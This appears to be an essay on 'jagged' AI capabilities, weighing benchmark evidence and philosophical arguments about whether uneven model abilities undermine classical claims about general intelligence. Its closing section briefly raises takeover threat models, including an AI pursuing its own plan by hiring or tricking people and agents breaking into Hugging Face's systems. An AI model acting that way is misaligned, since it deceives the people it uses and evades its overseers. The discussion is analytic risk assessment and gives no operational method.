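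Checkable answers cannot be the whole explanation, because counting is easy to check. A program can draw 37 dots and mark the model's answer. Developers also have to decide that a skill is worth training, and customers who pay for software engineering may care little whether a model can count dots.

Splitting text into tokens caused some well-known failures. A model receives a word such as "strawberry" as one or more numbered fragments, so its input doesn't list the letters. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for working with letters. GPT-5 got full marks although it still works with tokens, so a model can overcome this by learning how words are spelled. Shrinking pictures before the model receives them could remove detail in a similar way, but Astra still counted badly when Su and colleagues sent it pictures at their original size.

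A model may count badly because it has had too little practice, but a model with fixed weights lacks long-term memory because it has nowhere to store what happened yesterday. Companies work around this by letting models take in very long texts or use a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues called such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness and makes the system look more general than it is. They doubted that long texts would be enough for work that builds up over weeks. People use notebooks and search engines too, as Morris and colleagues pointed out, so a fair comparison should give tools to both sides or to neither. But a model has to use its notes in place of the long-term memory that people already have.

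Few of the models' failures on easy visual questions come from faulty reasoning. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53%, the model had missed or misjudged something visible, and in 41% it had failed to infer something not visible, such as a person's motive. Only 5% came from bad reasoning about the right facts, which helps explain why longer reasoning improved the scores so little.

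### Are the gaps closing?

To find out whether the unevenness is shrinking, researchers have to give older and newer models the same test. The table compares their results on tasks that are easy for people.

| Task | Earlier model | Later model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive questions about pictures and videos | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 53.6% | 93.1% |
| The same questions | Claude Opus 4.8: 23.5% | Claude Opus 5.5: 44.6% | 93.1% |
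| Recognising objects, actions and colours | GPT-5.6 Sol: 38.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 66.7% | 100%, by selection |
| Counting | GPT-5.6 Sol: 10.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 27.5% | 100%, by selection |

These are large gains for models released within months of each other, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. On the intuitive questions, the gap between people and OpenAI's best model narrowed from 63 points to about 40. The smaller models' scores hardly changed. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Luna.

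A model can catch up with people at a task without becoming more even, because its other abilities improve too. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol both at recognising things and in the broader category that includes counting, but the gap between these abilities grew from 27 points to 35. After adjusting for points being harder to gain near the bottom of the scale, the gap was about the same for both models. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores were also no more even for GPT-5 than for GPT-4. The two Gemini models did become more even, but only on two tests, and scores on one of these were close to the maximum.

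The choice of tests is also a problem, because once models can pass a test, researchers usually stop using it and write another about something models still fail. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, and described the rest as "human-easy by construction and model-hard by evaluation". *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) introduced 85 visual questions, on which three people averaged 96.1% and GPT-5.5 answered nine correctly, or about 11%.

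Developers of tests that are difficult for people also aim for low model scores. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions on which OpenAI's o1 scored 8% in early 2025. Its makers wanted low scores, according to a commentary from the University of Sydney (2026). Models will therefore look more uneven on a collection of current tests than they would on a random sample of what people do.

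The same habit can exaggerate how quickly gaps close. A score near zero can only go up, and once a test is public, developers can train for it. Some questions also get into a test because older models happened to get them wrong, and a newer model may answer them correctly without being any better. Testing successive models on a random sample of human mental tasks would avoid most of these problems, but nobody has assembled one. For now, the best-supported conclusion is that particular gaps often shrink within a year, but the overall unevenness has not clearly shrunk.

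### Crossing the human range

Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein close together on a line of intelligence. If an AI improves steadily along that line, it should cross the human range quickly and only once.

Some fields fit the prediction that AI would cross the range of human skill quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, released in 2023, 4 points out of 10 for mathematics, with none for geometry or calculus. About two years later, general models reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On puzzles, the researchers who devised the four-skill index expected models to go from the level of an average person in mid-2026 to that of a specialist by spring 2027 and a top performer by mid-2028, if the recent trend continued. Chess took much longer. The program Mac Hack first beat a person in a tournament in 1967, and the world champion did not lose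 a match to a computer until 30 years later.

The prediction of a single crossing has clearly failed. Computers passed people at arithmetic before Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. Those were narrow systems, but pretrained models show the same spread. Every model since 2023 has scored above the human tiers on the science skill in the four-skill index, while the best model of late 2026 is still far worse than an ordinary adult at counting things in a picture. The gap between these two crossings is therefore already more than three years and still growing.

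A model may therefore reach "human level" on very different dates, depending on whether the term means that its average passes the human average or that its weakest ability does. Morris and colleagues preferred to track the weakest abilities, treating them as a floor with stronger abilities as peaks above it. They thought an AI could replace workers in some industries before it was expert at everything, provided its floor was high enough and its peaks were in the right areas. If the floor stayed very low, even strong peaks were less likely to have much effect. They also noted that peaks in programming could speed up AI research.

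Morris and colleagues thought the unevenness was more likely to last, but they also considered that it might be temporary. A sufficiently advanced AI might find its own weaknesses and train itself out of them. The remaining crossings could then come close together, much as Yudkowsky imagined, even though the earlier ones were decades apart.

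## Does uneven depth undermine the vindication?

People who think pretrained models partly vindicate the classical theorists rely on the breadth claim, that one system can perform well in many unrelated domains. They do not need the evenness claim to be true. Weak spots threaten the breadth claim only if they are so severe or numerous that the system no longer performs well in enough domains. The disagreement is therefore about how much depth a broad system needs and which domains count.

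### Sufficient depth without perfection

Some writers thought generality had arrived well before the models of 2026. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared earlier language models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and had little memory by later standards, but its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, so it could do kinds of work that earlier calculating machines could not. Later computers were far better, but ENIAC was already general-purpose. On this view, a language model's weak spots, like ENIAC's slowness, don't make it less general. The comparison is imperfect because a slow computer still gets the right answer if it has enough time and memory, while a model that miscounts the people in a photograph often miscounts them again when it reasons for longer.

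Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a fuller case in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They defined general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of mental abilities. Breadth means having abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means performing strongly within those domains. They accepted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported, but thought that clear cases were sufficient. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

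Their answer to the problem of unevenness is that people are uneven too. Nobody knows everything or can do every mental task, so a test that required this would exclude every human. Erika Johnson's article for the University of California lists four things they said general intelligence does not require: perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, and abilities beyond those of people. An octopus can control each of its eight arms independently, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people can't.

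Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. GPT-4.5 had reached this level by 2025, when people in an experiment judged the model to be human 73% of the time. The expert level includes gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

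Chen and colleagues also addressed cases in which a model miscounts the letters in a word but solves a very hard scientific problem, according to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), whose writer finds their conclusion plausible. People tend to take the miscount as proof that the intelligence is fake, which Chen and colleagues considered a bias towards the human pattern of strengths.

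A serious weakness doesn't rule out general intelligence. A blind person can't count the objects in a photograph, and a person with severe amnesia can't remember yesterday, yet either may be highly intelligent. In a comment on Daily Nous, David Duffy compared the models' faults to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and argued that such a condition doesn't mean someone lacks general intelligence.

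No human excels at everything, so a model should not have to either. But the gaps that researchers have measured in the models of 2026 are often in things that ordinary adults do without effort. None of the three levels sets a minimum across such tasks, so a model can reach the expert level mostly on its strengths. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57 out of 100 and reached a different verdict, largely because they subtracted points for every gap.

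### Which tasks count?

The philosopher Daniel Story, in the comments on Daily Nous, pointed out a tension in the commentary. Chen and colleagues used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the mental tasks that a human can do, yet they called the objection that language models have no bodies biased towards humans. They argued that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Story replied that the definition itself is based on humans, and that controlling one's movements is among the things human minds do. An alien on the radio might be very intelligent without meeting the definition.

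Defending the models' weak spots one at a time has a serious problem, because a defender can excuse any weakness by switching between two standards. If the standard is what humans can do, then failures at counting, handling objects and remembering what happened last week all count against the models. If the standard drops tasks that only matter to humans, it is fairer to machines, but then "human-level" is the wrong description.

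In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro accused Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI. They said AGI originally meant flexible and reliable ability across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, whereas Chen and colleagues' commentary relied on benchmarks that developers can train for. They also said robustness was at the core of Legg and Hutter's definition, but Legg and Hutter's formula is an average and allows complete failure in some environments. Yudkowsky's definition provides a stronger historical objection because it is about learning new fields, and high scores in familiar fields do not satisfy it.

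Marcus and his colleagues also cited an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they found hard to reconcile with general intelligence. Such forecasts are weak evidence about breadth, because companies can be slow to adopt a capable technology. One would also expect low productivity gains from a broad system with a few bad gaps, since most jobs combine several kinds of work.

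Some other criticisms would apply equally to a model with no weak spots. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that an enormous table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argued that the known mechanism of token prediction already explains what the models do, so there is no need to suppose they are intelligent. But GPT-2 used the same mechanism and could barely summarise an article, so the mechanism alone doesn't explain why later models can do so much more. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, considered it circular to build a system to imitate signs of thought and then use those signs as the test. That is a good objection to relying on humanlike conversation, but it has much less force for programs and proofs, and Salvaggio himself accepted that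 code either runs or doesn't.

These critics raise a real question about what intelligence is, but the breadth claim is about performance. A system could cover many domains without thinking in the way Maudlin or Vannacci has in mind.

### What one strong result predicts

Unevenness does weaken one of Chen and colleagues' arguments. They pointed out that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and said that people should judge machines the same way. Maudlin replied that people also know much about how other humans came to behave as they do. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but has to look more carefully in a shop known to stock convincing imitations.

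We can infer a person's untested abilities from a short test because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar ways. A woman who passes a medical licensing exam can almost certainly also count the chairs in a room, remember what she did yesterday and say which answers she guessed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that such inferences are unreliable for language models, because being good at one kind of problem is a poor guide to how they will do on similar ones.

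Mitchell gives the example of a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so he has 190. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to simple word problems and found that every model they tested did substantially worse. They tested older models, and later ones may well ignore such details. But a gap between two nearly identical problems is more troubling than a gap between mathematics and laundry, because anyone who had seen a model solve the original problem would have expected it to solve the new one.

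Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks are consistent with Mitchell's view. They help a customer choose the better of two models, but they don't show whether that model will succeed at a particular task.

Chen and colleagues were therefore right that people need less evidence to credit a person with general intelligence than a model, but this is not simply a double standard, because showing that a model is broad requires testing each domain separately, and testing variations within each one. Unevenness means the breadth claim needs more evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false, and researchers have a lot of direct evidence for translation, programming, mathematics and medical questions.

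### Three profiles

How much a weak domain counts against a system depends on what one measures. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three invented systems get right in each of five domains.

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Planning | Vision | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Even | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
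| Uneven | 95 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 25 | 70 | 25 |

The specialist has the highest single score, the uneven system has the highest mean, and the even system has the highest minimum. Which system is the most intelligent therefore depends on the measure.

Many jobs need several skills at once, which would seem to favour the even system. Suppose that a job has one part in each domain, that every part must succeed, and that the scores are independent chances of success. The chance of completing the job is then the product of the five scores:

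$$P_{\text{even}} = 0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

$$P_{\text{uneven}} = 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 \times 0.25 \approx 0.10$$

The uneven system completes the job about 10% of the time and the even system 3%, even though the job includes vision, the uneven system's worst subject. Its four stronger scores more than make up for that weakness.

High scores in other domains can't make up for a very low score in vision. If the uneven system's vision score falls from 25 to 5, its mean only drops from 70 to 66, but its chance of completing the job falls to 2%, below that of the even system. The two systems have the same chance when the uneven system's vision score is a little under 8. Raising that score from 25 to 50 would double the uneven system's success rate, whereas a perfect mathematics score would raise it only from 10.3% to 10.8%. A developer who looked only at the mean would have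 no reason to prefer a point gained in vision to one gained in mathematics.

In practice, the chances are rarely independent, and workers can often check a result and try again. They can also get help. If a person takes over the visual part and always gets it right, the uneven system's success rate rises from 10% to 41%, while the even system's rises only from 3% to 6%. Uneven systems are much more useful in a team than their unaided success rates suggest, as long as somebody knows which part to take over.

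That condition is hard to meet when a system fails without warning. Marcus and his colleagues described an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often agreed with the people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models tended to answer confidently. Another reader of Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own answers might be wrong, and doubted that a language model could. A weakness does more harm when it is hidden, and neither the mean nor the minimum measures how well hidden it is.

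### Is there a scale of intelligence at all?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, rejected the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. The two philosophers were arguing against the familiar picture in which AI progresses from narrow systems to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. To put a number on general intelligence, one has to divide mental life into types of task, decide how much each type matters, score a system on all of them and combine the scores. Equally reasonable methods would give the same system very different scores. They concluded that any way of making these choices is arbitrary.

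Chilson and Schwitzgebel defined intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and said it is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. They called human intelligence "familiar" because other people recognize it, and AI "strange" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make. They built on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", AIs that surpass people in some areas and fall well below them in others. Like Schneider, they doubted that AI must become humanlike before it becomes superhuman.

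If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the evenness claim was badly framed, because a system has no overall level of intelligence. But their argument also defends the breadth claim against the common objection that one ridiculous error, such as an image program mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, proves a system isn't intelligent. They replied that optical illusions fool people in ways that would look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them. An error by itself shows only that the system has a blind spot, just as a high score on an IQ test shows only that it is good at IQ tests.

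Another reason a critic's best example of an error is weak evidence is that the critic selected it. Finding the silliest of thousands of answers shows only that the failure rate isn't zero, and estimating that rate requires a random sample. Companies choose their best examples too, so the same caution applies to a single impressive proof.

The arbitrariness of the weights matters less in some comparisons than in others, as the three invented profiles show. With equal weights, the uneven system is far ahead of the specialist. If we raise the weight on mathematics and divide the rest equally among the other domains, the specialist moves ahead only when mathematics counts for more than 93% of the total. If we raise the weight on vision instead, the even system overtakes the uneven one only when vision counts for more than 56%. Few people would defend either weighting, so people can disagree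 a great deal about how to measure breadth and still agree that one system is broader than another.

A comparison between a leading model and a person is much more sensitive to how the domains are weighted. The model is far ahead in some domains and far behind in others, so moderate changes in the weights can reverse the result. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote on Daily Nous that people are clearly more general than thermostats, calculators and probably most bacteria, but that some animals and artificial systems are too different from people for either side to count as more general. The philosophy blog *Turing cycles* (2026) called human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and answered the question in the title of the *Nature* commentary with both yes and no.

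Chilson and Schwitzgebel wanted to drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Their argument works well against describing a whole system as "human-level". It is less persuasive against "narrow", and they accepted that chess programs are narrower than humans on almost any plausible measure, which is the only contrast the breadth claim requires.

### Generality without intelligence

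Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, went further and argued that evaluators could do without the concept of intelligence. They proposed that researchers measure generality directly, as the average performance to expect across tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $t$ is a task, $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on that task, between 0 and 1, and $Q$ is a probability distribution over tasks. If all five domains in the example are equally likely, the uneven system has a generality of 0.70.

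They contrasted this with the belief that a hidden quality called intelligence enables a system to do many things. In their illustration, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot for good average performance across the three sports. Another assumes that all three depend on one "athletic intelligence" and tries to build that. The first robot learns all three sports, and the second fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The illustration shows that the two approaches are logically different, but it assumes that the sports share no common ability, which is the point in dispute.

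Dhar and colleagues also argued that overlap between tasks could explain why scores on different tests rise together, so there was no need to assume a single underlying ability. This is close to Thomson's theory of overlapping skills. If Dhar and colleagues are right, the breadth claim still holds, but Yudkowsky's explanation of it becomes doubtful. Legg and Hutter's account would be little affected, because their measure does not depend on how the agent works.

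Dhar and colleagues recognised that an average can't distinguish an even system from an uneven one, so they added a measure of how a model's successes are spread across levels of difficulty. The measure is based on earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. Suppose ten tasks run from easiest to hardest. One model solves the five easiest, and another solves every second task, starting with the easiest. Both score 50%, but the second model's successes are twice as spread out, so by this measure it is half as general.

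The measure reflects a sensible idea, that a system is easier to rely on if it fails only when tasks become hard. But a model that solved only the easiest task would have no spread and would score as infinitely general, so the measure is meaningful only alongside the average. It also requires someone to decide which tasks are hard. Counting the objects in a photograph is easy for people and hard for GPT-6 Astra, while the reverse is true of research mathematics. If people rank the tasks by difficulty, a model can score lower on generality just because its strengths differ from theirs.

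### General, but not in the expected sense

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and its risks, took a middle position in an online discussion. He accepted that language models are general in a sense, but thought it was a very strange one. He imagined people ten years earlier hearing that AI systems would one day talk about almost any topic, program expertly and do science exams at doctoral level. Those people, he suggested, would not have expected the same systems to keep losing at tic-tac-toe and be unable to work out how to stop.

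Sotala distinguished two kinds of generality. Developers can train a model to do an immense range of tasks, but the finished model is not good at learning a wide range of new things while it is running. This distinction closely matches the one between the breadth claim and the new-domain claim. It also explains why people who agree about the facts can disagree about whether the models are general. Chen and colleagues were describing what a trained model can do, while Yudkowsky's definition was about what a mind can learn.

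He made this remark before Astra learned unfamiliar video games in a single session. The contrast is now less sharp, though it still holds for learning that lasts.

Sotala concluded that "AGI" was no longer a useful term and that people should talk about specific abilities instead. He thought researchers had adopted it to set themselves apart when nearly all AI was narrow. Others in the discussion disagreed. One pointed out that many narrow systems are still in use, so the contrast still has a purpose. Another thought the exact list of abilities mattered less than whether together they could handle about as wide a class of problems as a human can. This second reply is close to Chen and colleagues' idea of sufficiency and has the same difficulty, because nobody has specified how much is enough.

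### What would have counted against the theorists?

If every weakness is compatible with general intelligence, no evidence could have counted against the classical theorists, and calling them vindicated would mean very little. To avoid this, one has to describe the results that would have counted against them.

Yudkowsky and the other classical theorists claimed that a general system was possible, and such a claim is hard to refute by waiting. If the best model of 2026 had been no better than GPT-2, Yudkowsky could have said that nobody had yet built a general system. None of the theorists claimed that one would exist by 2026, and Good's and Bostrom's forecasts of when machines would surpass people were separate from their definitions.

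Strong AI without breadth would have been much more damaging to the breadth claim than uneven depth. Suppose that by 2026 machines had matched experts in translation, programming, medicine and law, but only with a separate network for each, and that every attempt to combine the networks had made them worse. Each network would have resembled the specialist in the table, with a perfect score in a different field. The breadth claim would have been true at most in theory. A machine that could replace a biologist but learn no other job would have been even worse for Yudkowsky.

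Those outcomes were plausible. Hanson expected machines to acquire abilities piece by piece, and Drexler expected a collection of services. In 2018, McCann and colleagues trained a joint network that did worse overall than ten specialist networks. The breadth claim therefore ruled out a future that well-informed people thought likely, and it deserves some credit for turning out right.

A model that covered every field but never got beyond a beginner's level in any of them would also have been a bad result for the theorists. GPT-2 was rather like this in 2019. If larger models had stayed at that level while specialists kept improving, they would have shown that a single system can do many things, but not that it can do them well. The vindication therefore depends partly on depth, and one fair requirement would be competent professional performance in most of a list of unrelated fields, with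 the list drawn up before anyone tests the model. The uneven system in the example would pass if "competent" meant 60% and "most" meant three of the five domains, but fail if every domain had to reach 60%.

Chen and colleagues set no such requirement. They could reasonably say that any exact number would be arbitrary, but a rough number chosen in advance guards against wishful thinking better than the word "sufficient" does. Critics who respond to each new success by pointing to a different weakness should also be willing to say which profile would change their minds.

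### What the gaps do to each claim

The breadth claim holds even though current models are uneven, but it covers fewer domains if we count only those in which a model performs well rather than every domain it can attempt. In late 2026, the shorter list would include languages, law, programming and mathematics but leave out physical work and much of everyday vision.

For the shared-core claim, how closely related the strong and weak domains are matters more than how much a model's performance differs between them. Yudkowsky could accept that a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at handling wet laundry, since he allowed that an AI might be superhuman at engineering and still not very good at understanding people. He would find it harder to explain why models fail on small variations of problems they can already solve, and why training in mathematics helped so little with zebra puzzles.

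The gaps also count against the new-domain claim, although less directly. A person who is bad at an easy task can usually improve with a little practice. If a model could learn new domains as readily, it should be able to fix many of its own weaknesses once it encountered them. Instead, those weaknesses often remain until developers train the next generation of models.

Uneven depth weakens the evenness claim most, and Bostrom's 2014 book shows why that claim once seemed safe. In a passage quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, he wrote that the best AI was far below humans on "any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He then imagined a machine reaching rough parity with people and later overtaking them. In 2014 AI was so far behind that the choice of metric made no difference. By late 2026, the best models ranked above nearly everyone on a metric that gave most weight to science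 and mathematics, but below an ordinary adult on one that depended on their weakest everyday skill.

Uneven depth hardly affects the route claim. The use of text probably explains some of the particular gaps, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected any mind built very differently from a human brain to have an unfamiliar pattern of strengths. A system based on a few brilliant insights might have been just as uneven, with different gaps.

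### From breadth to danger

The classical theorists cared about generality partly because they thought it would make machines powerful enough to be dangerous. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that special problems arise only with machines general enough to "substitute for humans across the board". A machine with serious gaps can't do that, so for this route to danger, its weakest ability matters more than its average ability. Taking control of a country, for example, might require skill in strategy, persuasion, computer security and physical work, and a system that was hopeless at one of them might fail.

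That protection is limited, because a system can get help. People already supply the skills that AI models lack, and a malicious user could do the same. In the worked example, a person who took over the weakest part raised the uneven system's chance of success fourfold. An AI that pursued its own plan might hire someone to do the part it couldn't, or trick them into doing it.

Other dangers need only one or two strong skills. Good's intelligence explosion, for instance, mainly requires skill at designing machines. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 needed to be good at computing, and weakness at unrelated tasks, such as folding clothes, would not have made them less dangerous. Sotala pointed out more generally that a model could become extremely powerful in some domains while remaining far below people in others, and that anyone who asked only when AGI would arrive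 might overlook this.

Broad abilities aren't enough to make a system dangerous, however deep they are. Chen and colleagues compared language models to the Oracle at Delphi, which they said answered accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, another reader of Daily Nous, objected that a generally intelligent system should also be able to form new goals when its situation changes. If Chen and colleagues are right, a machine can be generally intelligent and still do nothing on its own. The theorists' warnings would then depend on a further argument about goals, which isn't affected by whether a model is bad at counting.

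Unevenness may also make dangerous abilities harder to notice. Schneider warned that people could be caught off guard if they expected AI to behave just like a human before it became superhuman. A person who repeatedly fails at simple tasks probably can't do something much harder, but an evaluator who watches a model miscount the chairs in a photograph learns almost nothing about whether it can break into a computer network.
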